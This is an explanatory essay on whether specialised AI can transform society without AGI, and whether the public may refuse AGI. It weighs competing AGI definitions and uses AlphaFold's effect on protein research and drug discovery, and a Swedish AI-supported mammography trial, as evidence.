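# Whether narrow AI can transform the world without AGI, and whether AGI should be built at all

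## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for work that ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or driving a car. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. In the 2020s a few companies built models that do many unrelated jobs, and several of those companies now aim to match people at nearly everything a human mind can do. That aim has started two arguments, which people usually have together. The first is about what AI must be able to do before it can change economies and societies. A collection of specialised systems may be enough, without a machine that matches people at nearly everything. The second is about whether anyone should be permitted to build such a machine, a decision that may belong to the public, who may refuse.

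Both arguments depend on a few terms that writers use loosely. Narrow AI means a system built for one task or one family of tasks, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. "Specialised system" means the same thing. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that handles many unrelated tasks. A current example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

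Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether any example exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed example of it either. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets an especially high bar, defining a superintelligence as more capable than a large organisation of humans, not just one gifted person. Some legal texts define superintelligence broadly enough to include AGI.

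Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, which Todd discusses in *Do we already have AGI?*, combines the two scales into a series of levels. A system that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks is "competent" AGI once it beats the median skilled person at them, "expert" AGI once it beats nine in ten, and superintelligent once it beats everybody. In a 2025 update, the researchers still rated the models of the time as "emerging", one level below competent.

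### Two definitions of AGI and the quarrel over its arrival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual mind as its standard instead of the labour market, and requires that an AGI "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for this with ten equally weighted components, including reasoning, memory and perception. These are derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human ability based on a century of psychological testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The largest deficit was in long-term memory storage.

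A single system can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. A model with full marks on nine components and a zero for storing memories would score 90% but still not be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, since their definition requires parity across the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point about the systems tested in 2025. But an employer could give the same model files to keep notes in, and if it then outperformed people at most paid jobs, it would satisfy the Charter. Conversely, a model might equal an educated adult on every test and fall short of the Charter because it cannot work for long without supervision, or because much paid work is physical.

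Testing has already produced something close to the note-keeping case. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The trained model was the same both times. Anyone judging whether the result shows general intelligence first has to decide whether the memory around a model counts as part of the model.

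Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's release that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." This was his personal opinion, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI. Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society observed that neither man named a definition or a test. Both also have money at stake, because Nvidia's chips trained the model and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

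The better argument that AGI has arrived is older than Astra and comes from people with nothing to sell. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) proposed judging language models as we judge one another, by breadth across domains and depth within them. All humans have gaps in their knowledge and make mistakes, so the standard cannot require perfection. Erika Johnson's account of the paper for the University of California lists its three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans make. Chen, Belkin and colleagues held that leading models had met the first two by February 2026. The autumn's results bear on the third. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow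 and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch. But several systems did this work, some of them unreleased, and no single model has shown everything that a company's models can do between them.

Sceptics tend to ask for an ability that AI still lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, does not expect AGI until 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes his standard, which Hassabis calls the Einstein test. An AI given only the science known before 1901 would have to arrive unaided at the papers Einstein published in 1905. Chen and colleagues object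 to demands like this, which almost every human would fail.

Whether AGI exists as of December 2026 therefore depends on the definition. AGI existed before Astra by the standard of Chen and colleagues. Nobody has shown that any system meets the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, because their published scores stop at GPT-5. It looks doubtful that Astra meets the Charter's, since it solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. In *Information Age*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, raised a deeper difficulty with the Charter's wording: what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the law could therefore change whether the same system qualifies as AGI.

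OpenAI and Microsoft, the companies with the most at stake in the definition of AGI, have stopped relying on it. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent expert panel confirmed AGI. That confirmation could also have ended Microsoft's access to some of OpenAI's confidential research. According to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the two companies replaced the panel with fixed dates on 27 April 2026, using 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for the licence to OpenAI's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term".

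### "Transformative AI" and its three levels

One way to avoid the quarrel is to classify AI by its effect on society, regardless of how closely it resembles a human mind. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this to explain why a charity should spend money on advanced AI. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether anything in a given field could compare. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10% chance of it within twenty years.

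Because that definition left much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI could become able to perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at about the cost of hiring people, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half its wages, in 2016. Or surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI could itself drive the change. He wanted a wider term than AGI because he could imagine AI that excelled in a small number of domains and lacked many human abilities but still had this effect.

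Readers routinely took "transformative" to mean something smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, written to correct them, charts six measures of human wellbeing and power over recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Muehlhauser warned that talk of AI as a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much milder.

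In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) kept Karnofsky's idea and put the milder meanings in separate categories. On their account, all transformations involve *practically irreversible* change, which no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would kill vast numbers of people, and nuclear weapons qualify because nobody can return war between great powers to what it was before 1945. Transformations differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how much they change measures of human progress and wellbeing).

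| Level | The change | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly within one domain or sector | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Mass surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible and broad enough to reach most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Language models; automated decision-making learned from stored data |
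| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

We can place a use of AI on this scale by asking whether people could still reverse the change, how far it has spread beyond its original field, and whether it shows in figures such as output or life expectancy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by a technology's *potential*, which makes the levels easy to qualify for, so a finished case should be held to the stricter test of what happened. The scale also measures how permanent and large a change is, regardless of whether it does good. A drug-discovery system that saved a million lives might rank below a surveillance network that no later government could dismantle.

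The last column of the table also complicates the hope of doing without general systems. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought radical change was possible without human-level AI, perhaps through many separate services that together covered most economic tasks. But one of their two candidates for the middle level was the language model, which has since become general-purpose. "Without AGI" is therefore a weaker condition than "with narrow AI alone", and evidence that radical change is possible without AGI may not show that narrow AI alone could produce it.

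### Two claims, neither of which follows from the other

The *sufficiency claim* is that specialised AI systems can transform economies and societies without AGI. It is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be true at one level, such as change within one sector, but false at another, such as change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The *choice claim* is that the public has the right to decide whether to build AGI, and may refuse. It concerns authority and values, so measuring what a protein model achieves cannot settle it.

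Someone can accept the sufficiency claim and still want AGI. Specialised systems might remake medicine and transport, but a general system might do more, or do it sooner. OpenAI's Charter comes close to this position, since it expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI" and also commits the company to trying to build AGI. Someone can also reject the sufficiency claim and oppose AGI without contradiction. She may believe that only AGI would ever cure the diseases she cares about, but expect people to lose control of it or think no company has the right to impose that risk on everyone else. She has to admit that refusing AGI means some people will die whom it could have saved.

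The two claims are connected because the more specialised systems can deliver of what people hope for from AI, the less a public gives up by turning AGI down. That is why advocates of restraint so often begin with the achievements of narrow AI. But giving up little is not in itself a reason to refuse AGI. The case against AGI also needs a premise about danger or consent, which the success of specialised systems cannot provide. The choice claim does not commit anyone to a particular answer either, since a person can insist on a public decision and then vote to build AGI.

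### What has become of "before general systems exist"

Advocates of specialised AI have often argued that narrow systems will change the world before general systems exist, which leaves time to decide about the general ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly wrote that AI might have profound and lasting effects well before it comes close to human-level intelligence. If "general systems" means general-purpose models, that period is over. If it means AGI, Chen and colleagues think the period ended some time ago, Brockman puts its end around September 2026, and Hassabis expects it to last another two or three years.

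This changes what counts as evidence for the sufficiency claim. Specialised and general-purpose systems now work side by side, so nobody can learn what specialised systems would do alone just by waiting. Anyone defending the claim has to show, case by case, that a specialised system did the work, that the work didn't need a general-purpose model, and that no such model was about to do it better. Older statements that some task "needs AGI" also have to be checked case by case to see whether the task did require AGI, because general-purpose models that may or may not be AGI have since done many such tasks.

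There is also a serious argument that the models already in use could bring large change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. The mental work that today's best models can do would become cheap even if no model ever improved again. They call this *cognitive industrialisation*, and they concede that the trend may slow or that useful work may come to need larger, more expensive models. If they are right, society would change without AGI, but the sufficiency claim would gain almost no support, because the change would come from general-purpose models rather than narrow AI.

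The choice claim has a different problem, which is that it is unclear what refusing AGI would involve. Refusal used to mean deciding in advance not to build it. For anyone who thinks AGI is already here, refusal would mean withdrawing a product from its users, which gets harder as firms redesign their work around AI and their staff lose the old skills. Everyone else can still decide in advance, but they have to specify what they are refusing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, defines AGI by the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A ban on "AGI" that included no such test would leave regulators to decide whether a system qualifies, a question that Microsoft and OpenAI first handed to a panel of experts and then took out of their contract.

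## How AlphaFold changed the study of proteins

AlphaFold is a good first test of the claim that narrow AI can transform the world without AGI, because its results can't be credited to a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, the version that made the name famous, in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT launched.

Nearly everything a living body does depends on proteins. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, and the forces between them pull the chain into a particular three-dimensional shape. That shape determines what the protein can do, including which other molecules it binds, and where a drug might attach. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. In the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the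 shape from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In half a century, researchers found about 130,000 unique structures this way, less than 0.1% of the number of proteins whose sequences are known.

A computer cannot fill the gap by trying every possible shape. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal observed in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ of them every second would take longer than the age of the universe.

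### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 gets most of its clues from evolution. Given a protein's sequence, it searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines them up so that each column shows the amino acids different species have at the same position. As *Starting at Go* explains, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to vary together, even if they are far apart along the chain. If a mutation replaces a small amino acid with a bulky one, the protein may keep working only in species where a smaller amino acid has replaced its neighbour. Two positions whose columns keep changing together are therefore probably close in the folded protein.

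A network called the Evoformer then works out how the positions relate to one another. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes it as keeping two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other stores what the network has inferred about where each pair of positions lie relative to each other. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 successive blocks. The pairs must also be geometrically consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The network therefore keeps revising each pair using the triangles it forms with every third position.

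Next, the structure module places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way, and moves and turns them until they form the protein's backbone. It also sets the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone. The pieces may drift apart while they move and break the chain, which lets the program correct one region without moving the rest. The result then goes back through the whole network for more rounds of refinement.

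AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the amino acid's predicted placement would agree with an experiment. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the actual accuracy of AlphaFold's predictions for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. Biologists can therefore use the scores to see which parts of a prediction to distrust.

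The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. The researchers then used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on the real and predicted structures together.

AlphaFold 2 is a very narrow system. It takes in protein sequences and, optionally, similar known structures, and outputs coordinates with confidence scores. Its designers built in knowledge about objects in space through the rule about triangles and the loose rigid pieces. AlphaFold 2 cannot predict what a protein does in the body or whether blocking it would help a patient.

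### The blind test and the database

Since 1994, protein modellers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published, and entrants predict those structures. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their correct positions. The assessors treated a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, at the fourteenth contest (CASP14).

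AlphaFold was far more accurate than the runner-up. Its typical error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reproduces the organisers' overall ranking, in which AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second team 92.1. Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist who helped to judge the results, predicted that the program would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything".

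Google DeepMind published the code in July 2021 along with about 365,000 predicted structures, covering almost all human proteins. A year later it released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those catalogued at the time. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* held over 260 million predictions, free for academic and commercial use. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

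### What happened to research on proteins

Researchers did not start depositing experimentally determined protein structures at a lower rate after AlphaFold's release, even though the program could predict structures in minutes. Hill and Stein found this in a sample of 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

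Habit may explain some of this, because structural biologists have spent careers learning to do these experiments. But the predictions also have limitations. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default state, whereas a drug designer may need to know its shape with a particular molecule attached.

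AlphaFold did change how experimenters work. To work out a structure from an X-ray pattern, they usually start with the known structure of a similar protein, but for unusual proteins there often wasn't one. They can now start with an AlphaFold prediction instead. Before 2021, researchers used a starting model about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative whose structure had been determined experimentally than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, and more than half of the starting models for the unusual proteins came from AlphaFold.

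Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a more favourable result. They used citations to identify researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 and compared them with structural biologists in general, matching people with similar earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work with the Innovation Growth Lab, which had support from Google DeepMind for the study but kept control of the method and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) has since publicised the result as an increase of "over 40%".

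Adopters are much more productive even though the field's total output has hardly changed, probably because productive people adopted AlphaFold first. Hill and Stein cite separate research that found this, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concede that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from differences in who adopts it. The field's total output is therefore the better evidence on whether AlphaFold increased the number of experimental structures.

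The evidence that AlphaFold changed *which* proteins people study is stronger. Hill and Stein examined 546,646 proteins from a curated catalogue. About 8% already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out. These serve as the comparison group, since AlphaFold added little for them. The rest gained a predicted structure almost at once. The solved proteins were already studied far more, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. They also left out papers that only reported a structure. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the others, and by 35–40% by 2024. Because this measure is relative, some of the gain may come from researchers shifting their attention away from the solved proteins.

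One of the papers behind those numbers is about fertilisation. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her team knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for sperm and egg to fuse, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. The team guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and confirmed it in the laboratory. The program provided a lead that the team would probably have missed, but people still had to ask the question and do the experiments.

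### Between a structure and a medicine

Lupas's prediction about medicine has fared worse so far. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules stick to a target protein. Hill and Stein found no rise in published tests of this kind on the newly predicted proteins up to 2024. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest rise. The lack of a rise doesn't seem to be because the useful proteins had all been solved already. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those.

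Their preferred explanation, which they call speculative, is that a structure is of little use to a drug company until somebody knows what the protein does. To find out, researchers disable the gene in cells or animals and watch what goes wrong. If the protein matters in a disease, chemists must find and improve a molecule that binds to it. The molecule must then go through toxicity tests in animals and three phases of trials in people. This process usually takes 10 to 15 years. Even with the faster reviews that regulators created for the AIDS emergency, the first HIV protease inhibitor, saquinavir, reached patients in 1995, six years after researchers published the structure of the viral protein.

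AlphaFold's successors speed up the chemistry of drug design. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, reported in February 2026 that its own system, IsoDDE, had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how drug molecules sit in proteins. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists choose which ones to make (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). But when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, the results it reported were all preclinical, and its first medicines were still on their way to human trials.

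Other companies' drugs are further along, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Drug and condition | Position in November 2026 | Role of AI | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Under FDA review; 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11–13% on placebo | Machine learning with physics-based simulation | FDA decision in early 2027 |
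| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Phase 3, about 320 patients; first dose in September 2026 | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule | October 2029 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people | AI improved an antibody | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib would be weak evidence for AlphaFold, even though headlines may well call it the first "AI drug". Its discoverers identified the compound in 2020, before AlphaFold 2 was available, and their head of research rejects the label. The label fits rentosertib better. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The new trial lasts a year for each patient because doctors need that long to see whether the drug slows the scarring, and better molecular design would not shorten that time.

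AI-discovered drugs seem to pass Phase 1, the first test of safety, more often than other drugs, but Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage may not last into later trials. One closely watched candidate for the nerve disease ALS has already failed at an early stage. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25–30% pass Phase 3, so six or seven in a hundred pass all three. If every drug passed Phase 1, only eight to ten would. Most failures happen in the later trials, which test whether the drug works, and that depends mainly on whether the original idea about the disease was right. These trials are slow, which limits the gain from speeding up the other steps.

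### How large a transformation

On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, AlphaFold is *narrowly transformative*, since its effect on protein science is practically irreversible. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that people had downloaded the entire archive of predictions more than 18,000 times, so nobody could now withdraw it. By the time Google DeepMind dissolved the AlphaFold team, researchers elsewhere had reproduced and extended much of its work, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026).

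The case that AlphaFold has reached the scale's broader middle level is much weaker. Its use has spread well beyond structural biology, and medical science accounts for about 30% of the papers that build on it indirectly. But most of those indirect links are chains of citations, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say probably overstate real use. Hill and Stein found that about 2% of the protein papers in their catalogue cited AlphaFold directly in 2024. That is a very large share for a single tool, but it shows influence on research, and nobody has yet shown an effect on life expectancy or economic output.

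AlphaFold also meets most of the requirements of the sufficiency claim. A specialised system did the work without a general-purpose model, and six years later the leading structure predictors are still specialised. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released ESMFold2, which it says beats AlphaFold 3, along with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. ESMFold2 is built on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of human text (Biohub, 2026). *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) quotes a specialist who wonders how well it handles proteins very unlike the known ones.

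The separation is getting harder to maintain, though. Isomorphic Labs now combines its prediction models with AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, told the *Financial Times* that the company had given up its nine-year strategy of one project per scientific challenge. According to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), it now emphasizes systems that run on Gemini, its general-purpose model, and help scientists across their research. If such a system finds a drug by calling on a structure predictor, both the general-purpose model and the narrow one will have contributed to the discovery.

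### Why proteins suited a specialised system

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that a system like AlphaFold works best on a problem with a defined objective, a vast number of possible answers, and plenty of data or a good simulation. Many sciences have problems with a vast number of possible answers, but the other two conditions are rarer. Protein science had met both by the time Google DeepMind began working on it.

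CASP supplied the objective by scoring every method on the same proteins, with the answers hidden. The engineers could therefore tell whether a change had helped, and nobody could fool themselves about the results. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, thinks the company chose the problem because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

The data took much longer to collect. The Protein Data Bank opened in the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins solved by experiment at about 100,000. At $100,000 each, that is roughly $10 billion of laboratory work, nearly all of it done by people who weren't planning to train an AI. Genome sequencing had separately filled public databases with the related sequences that AlphaFold aligns. A company that wanted to do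 the same in a field without such archives would first have to pay for the experiments or persuade thousands of rival laboratories to share their data.

The next steps in drug discovery lack these advantages. Only 1% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's catalogue have a published measurement of how a drug-like molecule acts on them, and companies hold many other useful measurements that they do not release. No contest like CASP tests predictions of whether blocking a protein will cure a disease. A program could propose a thousand targets in an afternoon, but its designers would wait years for trials to show which were right, and would have very few results to train the next version on.

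## Breast screening and the effect of automating a single task

AlphaFold sped up one step in finding a drug, but the clinical trials that follow still take years. That gain is hard to quantify, since each drug takes its own route to patients. Breast screening is easier to measure because every scan goes through the same few steps. Researchers in Sweden counted how many readings radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, did with and without AI.

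Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of healthy women every year or two to find cancers early. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each X-ray, or mammogram, because the second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. Many countries struggle to do this because they have too few breast radiologists, and two readers still miss some cancers. Cancers found between screenings, called *interval cancers*, are generally more dangerous than those found by screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that when radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of these cases.

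Radiologists had good reason to want a proper trial of AI, because earlier software had disappointed them. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. The programs had done well in earlier tests, but Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that doctors at seven clinics that adopted them did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer than before.

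### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers running the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, a narrow AI system called Transpara analysed each mammogram first. It rates the risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and can mark suspicious areas on the image. ScreenPoint Medical developed it on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy.

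One radiologist read each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the radiologists read the images unaided and then looked again with the program's marks switched on. The program also flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist always made the final decision. Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit did all the reading, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

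Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how well the program sorted the scans by risk. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group, 136 of them among the 490 women whom the program had flagged as riskiest. Six were among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, so radiologists read about 5,000 of those low-risk mammograms for each cancer they found.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

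| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
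| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI therefore caught more cancers without raising more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. Most of that reduction came from the rule about scores, because about 92% of the women in the interim analysis scored below 10 and had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. That alone would cut readings by 46%, but the researchers also counted discussions of doubtful cases as readings in both groups, which brings the figure down to 44%. Since a person still looked at every mammogram, this design could hardly have cut readings by more than half.

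### What the trial leaves open

In the trial, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to test whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly ruled that out. This matters because the case for using one radiologist instead of two depends on not missing more cancers.

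Part of the rise in sensitivity probably came from finding cancers that would not have surfaced before the next round of screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). These two differences should have been much closer if every additional cancer would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Some of the others were probably slow-growing cancers that the next round would have caught. Some may never have harmed anyone, in which case treating them did harm without any benefit. Chance differences between the groups may also explain part of the gap.

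Doctors worry about this most with *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 and the control group had 45. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade type, which is the least likely to become dangerous, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took this as a sign of real benefit. The next rounds of screening should help settle the question, because fewer cancers should turn up later if AI is mainly finding them earlier.

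Nobody yet knows whether the women in the AI group will live longer. The trial used a single reading unit, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with newer staff might do worse. The same panel cites non-randomised studies elsewhere that found 17–18% more cancers with AI, which makes it less likely that the Swedish result reflects only local conditions. MASAI's results don't show what would happen if AI read the low-risk mammograms without a radiologist.

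### The limit on what one task can save

Suppose a job takes an hour and one task takes up a share *s* of that hour. If a machine makes the task instantaneous, the rest of the job still takes 1 − *s* hours, so a worker can do at most 1/(1 − *s*) jobs in the time one used to take. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also applies to how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

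In the trial, *s* was 0.44 of the reading, so the same amount of reading would cover about 1.8 times as many women, from 1/(1 − 0.44). This assumes that all readings take equally long, but Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time. They estimated that at 50 readings an hour, the interim saving came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

The gain is smaller as a share of a radiologist's whole day. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent most of the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If the Swedish saving applied to all of their reading, it would free 44% of 36%, or about 16% of their day.

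| What becomes instantaneous | Share of the work (*s*) | Most that output can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 44% of the reading, ignoring all other work | 0.44 | 1.8 times |
| The same 44%, for a radiologist who reads for 36% of the day | 0.16 | 1.2 times |
| All of that radiologist's reading | 0.36 | 1.6 times |
| Nine-tenths of a job | 0.90 | 10 times |
| Ninety-nine hundredths of a job | 0.99 | 100 times |

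The 36% is a rough guide at best. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read, and for them the gain would be nearer the first row. But even instant reading would not speed up the rest of care. Someone still has to position the woman and take the X-ray, and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) puts the shortage of imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area alone at 600. The Swedish clinics also had 83 more women to call back and 76 more cancers to treat, so the AI reduced the work of reading but added work at the next stage.

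### Radiologists since Hinton's prediction

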